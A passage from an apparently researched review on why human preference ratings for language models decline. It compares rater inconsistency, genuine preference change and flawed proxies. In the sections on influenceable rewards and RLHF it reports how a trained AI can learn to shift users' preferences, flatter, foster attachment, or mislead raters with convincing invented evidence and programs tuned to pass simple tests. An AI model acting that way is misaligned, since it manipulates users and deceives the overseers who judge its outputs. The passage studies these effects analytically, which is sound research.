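| Constructed preference: the rater forms an opinion on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
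| Measurement artefact: the rater misreads the answer or the task | 4 | An answer that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference that is not yet settled | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, rated 63 and 85 |

Only one case in 44 looked to them like a genuine preference, and they describe even that one as an unsettled view rather than a change of mind. Ratings can clearly swing widely without any change in preference.

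The analysis can't show that preference change is rare, however. The researchers selected these cases because they were inconsistent, so the percentages describe only inconsistent ratings. They also relied on their own reading of each case to sort it, and none of their four categories was for people who had changed their minds. All the ratings came from a single round of data collection, which left little time for preferences to change. Some swings may also have a simpler cause, since PRISM participants rated up to four answers side by side and the same greeting may have looked better or worse depending on the answers shown with it.

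The second dataset, PluriHarms, consists of ratings of how harmful prompts are. The researchers compared ratings of prompts that meant the same thing but used different words, and about 17% differed by more than 30 points. One person rated the harm of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

Raters with above-average inconsistency also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the others, and leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistency therefore doesn't always average out. If a company's pool gradually fills with less consistent raters, its harm ratings may fall as though people had become more tolerant.

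### Criteria that form during grading

Raters may also discover what they want by looking at outputs. Shankar and colleagues (2024) called this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They watched nine software practitioners use a tool for writing automatic checks on a language model's output. The model's task was to pick out well-known people and things mentioned in tweets and describe each in a sentence. The practitioners had to grade some of its outputs and decide which criteria the checks should enforce.

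Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded, within a session of about an hour. They wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two of them at first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they decided that it was enough for most of the items to be proper nouns. Another participant said of a similar problem, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

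Such changes don't necessarily move the target. If a grader notices a fault that would always have bothered them, their later grades are closer to what they prefer on reflection. The relaxed rule about proper nouns is more ambiguous, because the two graders may have realised they never wanted the strict rule, or they may have lowered their standards to suit the model. Either way, labels from the beginning and end of a session may follow different rules. Trying to stay consistent can also make labels worse. One participant twice gave a bad grade only to match earlier grades.

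*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found the same pattern, with participants tending to add criteria about formatting and readability after seeing outputs. It raised the same doubt about whether this is genuine criteria drift or only a response to the particular outputs they saw. Later work has concentrated on tools that accommodate the effect. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), for example, describes a scoring tool that derives its criteria from examples because users often cannot state them in advance.

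Repeated exposure may change a rater's taste as well as sharpen it. In the study of "rather than", one of the two annotators reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase. Consistent with this, that annotator marked 11.5% of uses from 2026 papers as annoying in the main set and 17.9% in a later set. But the two sets contained different sentences, and the other annotator's share fell from 8.3% to 5.0%.

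People can also change a rating because they learn something about the answer. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated their own chatbot conversations and then rated 71 of them again about 44 hours later. Trust ratings changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of them. These numbers are weak evidence because the study had so few participants and only one of the five measured qualities showed a statistically significant change. The participants' explanations are more useful. One participant had confidently passed on a chatbot's account of a workplace policy, then learned from a colleague that the policy had been repealed.

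That participant valued accuracy all along, and the first rating was too high because the participant had not yet checked the answer. The target stayed the same and the later rating was closer to it, although a developer looking only at the ratings would have seen a change.

### How labelling conditions change

Agreement between raters can fall over a long labelling project. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, with the same three people labelling throughout.

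Two of the students increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, which suggests that they were paying less attention. Timing had an even stronger association with agreement, which was 0.98 on tweets that all three labelled within a minute of one another and 0.65 on those they labelled more than a day apart. The students spread their work out more in later batches, as university deadlines approached, so the time gaps may partly reflect fatigue. The near-perfect agreement within a minute could also mean that the students were conferring.

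The students judged sentiment, not preferences, and the study measured agreement between them instead of retesting each one, so it cannot show whether any one student's standards changed. But the study shows that labels can deteriorate badly within a single project even with the same annotators, so developers shouldn't assume that a difference between early and late batches reflects a change in preferences.

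Prompts change too, especially where the public supplies them. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote on the answers. Its operator, LMArena, examined votes from April to July 2025 and found that the shares of coding questions and hard prompts rose substantially, while the shares of mathematics and creative writing fell. A model that was weak at coding could have won a smaller share of votes over these months even if raters' preferences had not changed.

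The share of prompts labelled as testing instruction following also dropped, largely because LMArena had started categorising prompts with a different language model, which applied that label more strictly. In May the site had also introduced an interface that let visitors continue a conversation with a new pair of models after voting. Including votes from these later turns lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A developer who compared scores from before and after the change could easily have mistaken the effect of the new interface for a change in raters' preferences.

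LMArena also estimated how much an answer's style affected the votes, and that effect stayed fairly stable over the three months. This is some evidence that voters' tastes were changing less than their questions, though three months is a short period.

### What changes over months and years

The largest study of change over time also uses Arena votes. Chen (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, including only models whose versions stayed fixed. Visitors could vote for one of the answers or say both were bad. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. But in 2024, when visitors chose a winner, they chose the stronger model as often as before.

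Across the whole site, the share of "both are bad" votes ended close to where it began, even though the models had become much better. Visitors' standards seem to have risen along with the models. But harder questions could produce the same pattern, since an unchanged model will fail more often on them. Holding the models fixed does not control for changes in the questions or the visitors.

Even if visitors did become generally stricter, that would lower absolute ratings without giving developers a reason to change the policy.

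The most direct evidence on what people want from chatbots comes from Kirk and colleagues, who brought back 530 of the PRISM participants in September 2025. In 2023, each participant had written a few sentences about how an AI system should behave. When they saw their statements again, 92% agreed that these still described their preferences. Nearly half edited them, but mostly in small ways. Personalised guidance was the only theme the researchers identified that became significantly more common, with the share of participants asking for it rising from 42% to 50%.

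This stability is striking because the participants had become much more experienced with language models. The share who used them every day rose from 5% in 2023 to 32% two years later, and the share who had never used one fell from 19% to 2%. Such experience can affect preferences, as experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found for people's choice of whether to confide in an AI or a human.

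However, people may be inclined to endorse their own words, and they can still want honest or helpful answers in general after many of their preferences about particular answers have changed. The participants did not re-rate their old comparisons, so the 92% figure is weak evidence of whether they would still make the same choices.

Their behaviour provides a partial check. Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on the pooled ratings from 2023. In 2025, the returning participants wrote new prompts and compared four models' opening answers. They chose the original Llama model 22.0% of the time, the fine-tuned model 28.5%, and a version adapted to each participant's own old ratings 31.8%. Ratings nearly two years old were evidently still useful for predicting what these people liked.

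Part of the lasting preference was for longer answers. The fine-tuned models wrote more, and every extra 100 characters multiplied an answer's odds of winning the opening comparison by 1.57. Controlling for length removed much of the advantage of the model trained on pooled ratings. These opening answers averaged only about 350 characters, so the result does not show that people would welcome an assistant that wrote pages, but it also gives no sign that they had tired of longer answers in general.

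Other preferences may change faster. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. At each survey, participants described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks and rated, on a seven-point scale, six preferences that it might affect. They rated the same six again at the next survey. After 17.5% of the 470 events that went ahead and had complete ratings, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points.

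Three points is a large move on such a scale, but the figure depends heavily on that threshold. The share of events rises to 46% if a two-point move is enough and falls to 7% if four points are required. Some of these moves must be ordinary inconsistency, and the estimate includes no comparison with preferences rated again after two uneventful weeks. Participants also picked the preferences they thought the event might affect, which makes change more likely. Most of them worked in data annotation or AI training, so they resemble professional raters, but the questions were about food, work, risk and other parts of daily life, not chatbot answers.

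There is little direct evidence of large preference change in real training data, partly because few datasets could reveal it. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the more widely used preference datasets lack the repeated items or time records needed to study inconsistency, and that the same person rarely rates the same output twice.

Researchers who want to test training methods on changing preferences therefore simulate the change. In the main experiments of *PEARL* (2026), the rewards of some simulated users suddenly reverse, so that they dislike what they used to like. A more gradual version shifts 75% of the users towards the opposite preferences over three rounds of training and then holds them there. Li and colleagues stay closer to human data, giving each life event a 15% chance of changing a simulated user's preferences, based on their survey findings. These simulations can show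 how a method handles a known change, but they are not evidence that real raters change as much. None of the human studies found anything close to three-quarters of people reversing what they want from a chatbot.

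## Can the model change its raters' preferences?

Raters read the model's outputs, and many use such models every day, so the outputs can change what they like. Optimisation may then change the target as well as the policy. In that case, a moving target and a flawed proxy may not be separate causes of falling ratings, as they would be if raters' preferences changed only for reasons unrelated to the model.

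Suppose the raters of the long-winded assistant see only long answers for six months and come to find short ones careless. The reward model overvalued length at the start, but it is now a reasonably accurate model of the raters' preferences, only because the assistant trained on it has changed those preferences, moving the target towards the proxy.

### When a rating depends on the person's state

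*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this case. Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a fixed reward function that scores each step.

In a Dynamic Reward MDP, the person has a state too, written $\theta$. It includes anything that affects how they evaluate the system's actions, such as their preferences, beliefs and mood. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and an action can change both the world and the person:

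$$(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) \sim \mathcal{T}(\,\cdot \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

The same action can therefore have several scores, one for each state the person might be in. The formalism does not specify which of these scores the system should maximise.

In the paper's main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Bob's scores for each action are:

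| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | −100 | +10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | +100 | −100 |

Suppose the system maximises the total of Bob's ratings, and Bob rates each step as he feels at the time. Over two steps, showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 and then +100, totalling 0, while doing nothing earns 20. Over three steps the totals are 100 and 30, and over ten steps they are 800 and 100. Showing him conspiracy theories scores 110 points less than doing nothing on the first step, but 90 more on each later one. With three or more steps, the best policy is therefore to convert Bob, even though he strongly opposes it at first.

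A policy trained for high total reward can learn to convert Bob without a separate goal of changing him, because his reactions are part of the environment and his ratings improve after the conversion. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for deterministic settings in which the person has two possible reward functions and can't return to the first. If the person's average long-run rating can be higher after the influence than without it, the best policy over a long enough horizon is to influence them.

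Bob's total of 800 as a conspiracy theorist, compared with 100 otherwise, shows that he is better off only if a point from one Bob is worth the same as a point from the other, and the ratings don't establish that. Carroll and colleagues give a second example to show how much depends on this assumption. A person rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in their original state, and at 25 and 20 in their changed state, so they prefer inaction in both. Over ten steps, inaction earns 50 points, but influencing the person until the last step earns 185. The system goes against a preference that never changed because the changed person gives higher ratings.

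The higher marks reflect a general change in strictness, so they would not affect a reward model fitted to comparisons of the two actions. The risk is greater for systems trained on absolute ratings or on engagement such as clicks, as Carroll and colleagues say many recommender systems are. Comparisons offer less protection in Bob's case, because he changes his mind about which action is better.

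### Shorter horizons

Influencing Bob doesn't increase total reward within two steps, so developers might try to prevent influence by having the system plan only a short way ahead. This removes some kinds of influence but can encourage others. Clickbait, for example, gets a high rating now but makes the user trust the system less later. A system that plans only one step ahead will choose it, because only a longer horizon includes the loss of trust. YouTube experimented with longer horizons partly for this reason.

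It is also hard to be sure that a system is short-sighted. A recommender may choose one video at a time but learn from how long each viewing session lasts, which also depends on later videos. Carroll and colleagues argue that if developers repeatedly deploy and retrain such a system, it should eventually reach the same policy as one that plans ahead.

Developers of chat models usually train on single answers, so there may be no later steps in which the system could make up the reward it lost by influencing a rater. But the rater judges an answer after reading it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this resembles scoring the system by the person's final preferences, which rewards influence even over a single step. Bob gives the system 100 if it has just converted him and only 10 if it has done nothing. Similarly, when an answer changes a rater's preferences in its favour, the rater scores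 it by the new preferences. Carroll and colleagues interpret flattery and false authority in chat models partly as products of this incentive.

### Fixing the original preferences

Another option is to record what the person wants before the system can influence them, and to use that record throughout. This is one way to interpret ordinary training against a frozen reward model.

Scoring the policy by Bob's recorded preferences works if he starts in his natural state, because he then scores every conspiracy theory at −100. If he was already a conspiracy theorist when the developers recorded his preferences, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he later loses interest, the policy will convert him back, because only the recorded preferences count. Collecting new labels may not help, because Bob will ask for more conspiracy theories if he is still a conspiracy theorist.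 Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in.

A fixed record of preferences does not always prevent influence either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but does nothing about it. If his assistant pushes him into it, he will hate being a poet. An assistant that follows his original preferences would still push him into it and keep him at it, however unhappy he becomes.

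Lock-in can also arise without a fixed reward. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. Each assistant keeps a running average $M$ of its user's past values and pulls the user's current values $V$ towards it:

$$M_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)M_t + \lambda V_t, \qquad \Delta V_{\text{AI}} = \alpha\,(M_t - V_t).$$

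If $\lambda$ is small, the assistant learns slowly and its picture of the user becomes out of date. If $\alpha$ is large, it pulls the user strongly towards their past values. When social conditions change, such assistants hold people to values that suited the old conditions. The simulated users also rely more on an assistant that agrees with them, so a user and an assistant can both lag behind changes in the world without the user having any reason to stop using it. However, the pull towards past values is an assumption of the model, so the simulations are not evidence that real assistants have this effect.

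### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose evaluation counts. The table shows what each would do to Bob, starting in his natural state and with at least three steps to go, and to Derek:

| Notion of alignment | Whose evaluation counts | Converts Bob? | Makes Derek a poet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Yes | No |
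| Final reward | The person at the end | Yes | Yes |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | No | Yes |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | No | Yes |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system must not alter how they change | No | No |
| Myopic reward | The person now, judging only the next step | No | Yes |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen in advance as the right one | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
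| ParetoUD | Every version of the person, each of whom must find the system at least as good as inaction | No | No |

ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, allows influence only if every version of the person accepts the result. Among the policies that pass this test of "unambiguous desirability" (UD), it picks one that cannot be improved for one version of the person without becoming worse for another.

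Only ParetoUD and constrained real-time reward leave both men alone, and they do so by having the system do nothing. That is a poor result for a system meant to help people change. In another of the paper's examples, Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising, but she is glad of the nudges once she is exercising. Under both rules, the trainer does nothing, because a nudge changes Diana's state and she objects to it when she is tired.

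Diana's example has the same numbers as Bob's. Most people would want the system to leave Bob alone, but many would want it to encourage Diana. No rule that uses only the scores and the effects of the actions can do both. Somebody has to decide, on grounds other than the ratings, that becoming energetic is a good change and becoming a conspiracy theorist is a bad one.

These toy examples show that each rule can fail, but not how often. They also make the problem easier than it is by assuming that the developer knows every version of the person and what would happen without the system, when even "doing nothing" is hard to define for a real chatbot.

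### What a month with a chatbot changes

Bob's ratings are invented, but two research projects have used random assignment to test whether chatbots change what real people want. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues ran trials with 3,534 UK adults. They added or subtracted a pattern in a Llama model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The warmer versions joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in getting to know the user.

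In the main trial, 2,028 people talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 people had a single conversation and came back a month later. The researchers did not train the models any further during the trials, so training could not explain any change in ratings.

In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people gradually tired of the relationship-seeking versions and came to like the others more. They rated both kinds about equally helpful, and the difference in helpfulness did not change significantly over the month.

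Attachment, by contrast, increased. Each week, participants reported how sad they felt when their conversations ended. Their sadness averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions and rose faster over the month, though mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. At the end, people who had used these versions were also 5.8 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future, after adjusting for their initial interest. A single conversation had no significant effect on this interest a month later.

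Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking". They classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more will show this pattern. The evidence for that estimate is modest, since the comparison was statistically significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.025). They found no measurable benefit to emotional or social health that would explain the increased wanting.

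It is not obvious which of these measures reflects the target. A developer would conclude from the engagement ratings that people valued warmth less by the end of the month, but from the demand for companionship that they wanted more of it. Engagement might also have fallen because people were satiated. People can tire of something without their taste changing, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that satiation should normally count as a change in reward. The greater demand for companionship is better evidence that people's preferences had changed.

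Training data usually comes from short interactions, and Kirk and colleagues conclude that such data overestimates how much people will like relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run. A model trained on first-session ratings would probably be too warm for its regular users, and its advantage in their ratings would shrink even if nobody trained it further. Raters who had never used the model would not show this decline, so they are a useful comparison group.

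The trials show that a chatbot can change what people want, but they don't show that preference-based training leads models to do so. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour had risen by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. Training on short-term approval could have caused this, but so could deliberate choices by developers.

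### Emotional support

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (August 2026) tested whether talking to an AI affects whom people choose to confide in next. In two of its experiments, participants said whether they would prefer to discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other. After a five-minute text conversation, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI for the future, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

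Most of that gap came from the people who had talked to a human. According to the group sizes in the paper, about 68% of those assigned to an AI had chosen one beforehand, so the share choosing AI rose by only about 2 points after the conversation. Among those assigned to a human, it fell from about 62% to 45.5%. This comparison is rough because the two questions were worded slightly differently, but it suggests that talking to a stranger for five minutes made people more willing to talk to strangers. Talking to an AI for the same time had little overall effect on a group that mostly preferred AI already. People also found their human listeners much less judgemental than they had expected.

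A longer study with OpenAI gives better evidence that using AI changes preferences. For 28 days, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Before and after, participants said whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues, and separately whether they would choose a human:

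| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Their own choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The group with non-personal topics used ChatGPT for the same month and hardly changed, so neither the passage of time nor general familiarity with the chatbot explains the shift. However, the answers are self-reports, and nobody checked whom the participants confided in afterwards. More than 2,500 people enrolled, but most dropped out or did not meet the inclusion requirements, and those who chat daily for a month may be unusually open to AI.

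It is also unclear whether people's underlying preferences changed. In the shorter experiments, people who talked to an AI found it more supportive and less judgemental than they had expected. Someone who chooses an AI for that reason may want the same kind of listener as before and have learned that an AI can be one. In that case, the target has not moved, and the earlier choice was mistaken. But the new belief could also be wrong. In Kirk and colleagues' trials, a month of emotional conversations with AI brought no measurable improvement in emotional health compared with a single conversation, though that comparison was not randomised.

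In the OpenAI study, participants were more likely to choose an AI afterwards if ChatGPT had often validated their feelings or expressed affection, even after the researchers controlled for their original choice and assigned topic. If raters also reward such behaviour, training on their ratings could shift users' preferences without anyone intending it. However, this is only a correlation, and people who were already becoming attached to ChatGPT may have talked to it in ways that drew out more sympathy.

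### When raters are the flawed proxy

A model can also raise its ratings without changing what raters want, by making mistakes that they don't notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each argument, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program.

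They compared judgements of each model's outputs before and after reinforcement learning. Raters approved of the outputs more often after training, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The raters also accepted many more wrong answers:

| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after | Change in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
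| Questions, with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programs, with a reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

The raters were looking for correct outputs throughout, and Wen and colleagues paid them more for judging correctly. They also did not put in less effort. Those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it. But the outputs had changed. The trained model's arguments were more consistent and contained more convincing invented evidence, and its programs were harder to read but better at passing the simple tests that raters tended to write.

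In this experiment, the raters were a fixed, flawed proxy for correctness. Training produced more outputs that they misjudged, as in over-optimisation against a reward model, except that people also miss these errors. Their ratings rise instead of falling, while the target score stays flat, so a developer who checks the reward model against new human ratings may find nothing wrong.

More time and information should correct a misjudgement of this kind. People who read the texts without a time limit supplied the correct answers, so careful readers could avoid the mistakes. But Bob, as a conspiracy theorist, would still ask for conspiracy theories after thinking it over. A Dynamic Reward MDP does not by itself separate these cases, because $\theta$ includes both beliefs and preferences, and a deceived person can give the same ratings as someone whose preferences have changed. Carroll and colleagues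 suggest that a developer could separate them by scoring each action as the person would if their beliefs were correct. This would require someone to decide which beliefs are correct.

### Doubts about the experiment

The figures from Wen and colleagues are weaker evidence about ordinary training than they first appeared. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the texts so short that between 86% and 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The reward models did not see the text at all. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward could only favour arguments that sounded right. When they repeated the training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

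They then reran the version based on Chatbot Arena votes, this time with full texts, a newer Llama model and some other changes. Accuracy now rose along with the reward, from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had fallen from about 52% to 50%.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original result to the missing text, but their follow-up test only partly supports this. When they cut the text again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text clearly prevented the model from learning to answer correctly, but it may not be the only reason the original model got worse.

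They did not repeat the human judgements or retrain on the other two rewards. In the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited answer length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. They would still be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

A forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team. They say that many training systems cut long inputs short, and that they withheld the text from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check it. They stand by their claim that the model learned to mislead people without anyone intending it. Their defence is reasonable for the reward model, since real raters often can't check everything, but less convincing for the model being trained, because few developers would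 knowingly train a model on questions it cannot answer.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can give a model an incentive to mislead. They dispute how often ordinary training has that effect, which an experiment with two small models and unusually poor information cannot settle. But the raters in that experiment accepted more wrong answers from the trained models while still trying to find the right ones, so approval can rise because a model exploits people's judgement, even if what they want hasn't changed.

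## Why do falling ratings not reveal their cause?

An average rating depends on which outputs the raters saw and how they judged them. Both can change between spring and autumn, and the average combines the two changes in a single number.

### Splitting the fall in two

Let $V(\pi, p)$ be the average rating that raters with preferences $p$ give to the outputs of policy $\pi$ on a fixed set of prompts. The old policy and the earlier preferences are $\pi_0$ and $p_0$, and the new policy and today's preferences are $\pi_1$ and $p_1$. Developers normally know $V(\pi_0,p_0)$ and $V(\pi_1,p_1)$. Adding and subtracting $V(\pi_0,p_1)$, the rating that today's raters would give the old outputs, splits the difference into two parts:

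$$V(\pi_1,p_1)-V(\pi_0,p_0)=\underbrace{V(\pi_1,p_1)-V(\pi_0,p_1)}_{\text{change in outputs}}+\underbrace{V(\pi_0,p_1)-V(\pi_0,p_0)}_{\text{change in preferences}}$$

This split is an algebraic identity devised for this problem, not a published finding about RLHF. It holds for any numbers because the added term cancels out.

Suppose the long-winded assistant's average rating fell from 6.0 to 5.2. If the developers saved the spring outputs, they can ask today's raters to judge them. Two possible results would lead to opposite conclusions:

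| Old outputs, rated today | Change in outputs | Change in preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 | 5.2 − 5.9 = −0.7 | 5.9 − 6.0 = −0.1 | −0.8 |
| 5.1 | 5.2 − 5.1 = +0.1 | 5.1 − 6.0 = −0.9 | −0.8 |

If the old outputs score 5.9, people like them nearly as much as in spring, and the new outputs are worse. If they score 5.1, today's raters rate the new outputs slightly higher, so going back to the spring model would lower the ratings a little further.

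The preference part includes anything that changes how people rate the same outputs, such as new instructions, different raters or greater strictness. Even a figure of −0.9 is therefore not necessarily a reason to change the policy.

An average can also hide changes that cancel out. If half the prompts are medical questions and half are requests for poems, raters might now rate the old medical answers 1.0 lower and the old poems 0.8 higher, and the average would fall by only 0.1. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) raise this problem for medical prediction in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* A model that is 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% accurate in another may be much less accurate for some group of patients in the second.

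Chatbot Arena votes come close to isolating the preference part, because Chen included only models that did not change. In all 14 pairs of models with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, visitors became more likely to call both answers bad, and the overall share of such votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The share also rose within individual voters, by 1.9 percentage points a month among the 24,508 voter identifiers that appeared over at least a month, so turnover among voters can't be the whole explanation. However, the identity assumes that prompts stay fixed, and Arena's prompts may have become harder.

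### The rating nobody can collect

Two sets of outputs and two sets of preferences make four possible averages:

| | Spring preferences | Today's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| **Old outputs** | 6.0, from the spring ratings | 5.9 or 5.1, if today's raters judge them |
| **New outputs** | Cannot be observed | 5.2, from the current ratings |

Developers can show saved outputs to people later, but the cell for past people's ratings of new outputs will always be missing. The identity doesn't need that cell because it compares old and new outputs only under today's preferences. It therefore measures preference change only on the old outputs.

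This matters when the new outputs have a feature the old ones lacked. Suppose the assistant began ending every answer with a suggested follow-up question during the summer, which it never did in spring. The old outputs score 5.9 today, so the output term in the identity is −0.7 and the preference term is −0.1. Two quite different histories fit these figures.

In one history, the spring raters would have found the suggestions just as irritating and given the new outputs 5.3. The reward model was wrong about suggestions from the start, and training exploited the error. In the other, the spring raters would have enjoyed the suggestions and given the new outputs 6.4, but people have since tired of the suggestions. Training improved the assistant by 0.4 points by spring standards, and a change in taste then lowered its rating by 1.2 points. Today's ratings of the old outputs are the same in both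 histories because the old outputs contain no suggestions.

The second history also shows that the split between outputs and preferences depends on which is changed first. Singh and colleagues describe the usual split for prediction models, which first changes the inputs while keeping the old relationship between inputs and outcomes, and then changes the relationship. For the assistant, this means changing the outputs first, so the middle step is the missing cell, new outputs under spring preferences. If that cell is 6.4, the split is +0.4 for outputs and −1.2 for preferences. Changing preferences first gives −0.7 for outputs and −0.1 for preferences. Both pairs add up to −0.8, but they differ because the change in taste affected ratings of the new outputs much more than ratings of the old ones.

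The spring reward model's scores can't distinguish the two histories. Training selected the new outputs for their high scores from that model, so the suggestions would score highly in both.

A fair comparison requires overlap, meaning that old and new outputs are similar enough for people to have judged the same kinds of thing at both times. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a method for prediction models that relies on this condition. In one example, a model trained on data from West Virginia to predict whether people have jobs was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. Maryland may have more of the people whose employment is hard to predict, or similar people may have different chances of employment in the two states. The method can test the second explanation only on kinds of people who live in both states.

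The method uses a shared distribution that gives weight to cases common in both datasets. If a case has probability $p$ in the old data and $q$ in the new data, its weight is proportional to $pq/(p+q)$. This weight is zero if either probability is zero, so the method never needs the missing cell. The method first moves from the old data to the shared distribution under the old relationship, then changes the relationship, and finally moves to the new data under the new relationship.

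When applied to outputs, the method can give too little weight to answers that optimisation has made common. In the earlier numerical example, heavy optimisation removed almost all the plain answers, while detailed answers went from 9% to 14% and padded answers from 1% to 86%. The formula gives detailed answers a weight of about 0.055, padded answers about 0.010 and plain answers almost nothing. Padded answers would therefore make up only about 15% of the shared distribution, so a change in taste about padding would affect the estimate far less than it would affect the ratings the assistant now receives. If the old model had never padded its answers, such a change would not affect the estimate at all.

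### What the usual records show

The usual records of a training run contain neither today's ratings of the old outputs nor the missing cell. The proxy score comes from a reward model fitted to the spring labels, and training pushes it up whether or not people's tastes are changing. The KL divergence measures how different the new outputs are from the old ones, not whether anyone likes them. If developers check the reward model against fresh comparisons and find that its accuracy has fallen, the old labels may be out of date, or the new outputs may be of a kind that the reward model always misjudged.

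Collecting ratings every month doesn't show why they are falling, because each month's raters judge that month's model, so every new average combines new outputs with new preferences. If training continues throughout, optimisation pressure and time increase together, and a steady decline could come from either changing preferences or increasing optimisation against a fixed but misspecified proxy.

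Using the same raters throughout rules out changes in who does the rating as the cause of a trend. In the evaluation programme described in *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), one reviewer scored every batch of an AI agent's work. Her scores alone still showed a trend of 0.124 standard deviations a month, compared with 0.102 in the main analysis, which adjusts for differences between reviewers. But if both reviewers' standards had shifted together, the effect would be "indistinguishable from movement in the agent", and the analysis has to assume that this did not happen.

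Even a complete record of a system's behaviour may not reveal why it behaves that way. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) gives a classroom example in which an agent moves around a grid of 25 squares, with a goal worth 10 points and pits that end the episode. When Jueng set the reward for entering a pit to +5, the agent ended up in a pit in all ten runs, and it did the same when the reward was +20.

When the reward for falling into a pit is +20, a pit is the best choice under the reward as written. When it is +5, the goal is still better, worth 6.38 against about 4.0 after discounting for delay, but the pit is closer and the agent kept falling in before it could learn the way to the goal. Jueng at first mistook this for a fault in the reward, and could correct the diagnosis only by computing the best policy exactly. Falling ratings can't be checked this way, because nobody can compute what last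 spring's raters would have thought of today's outputs.

### Classifying failures by the direction of the scores

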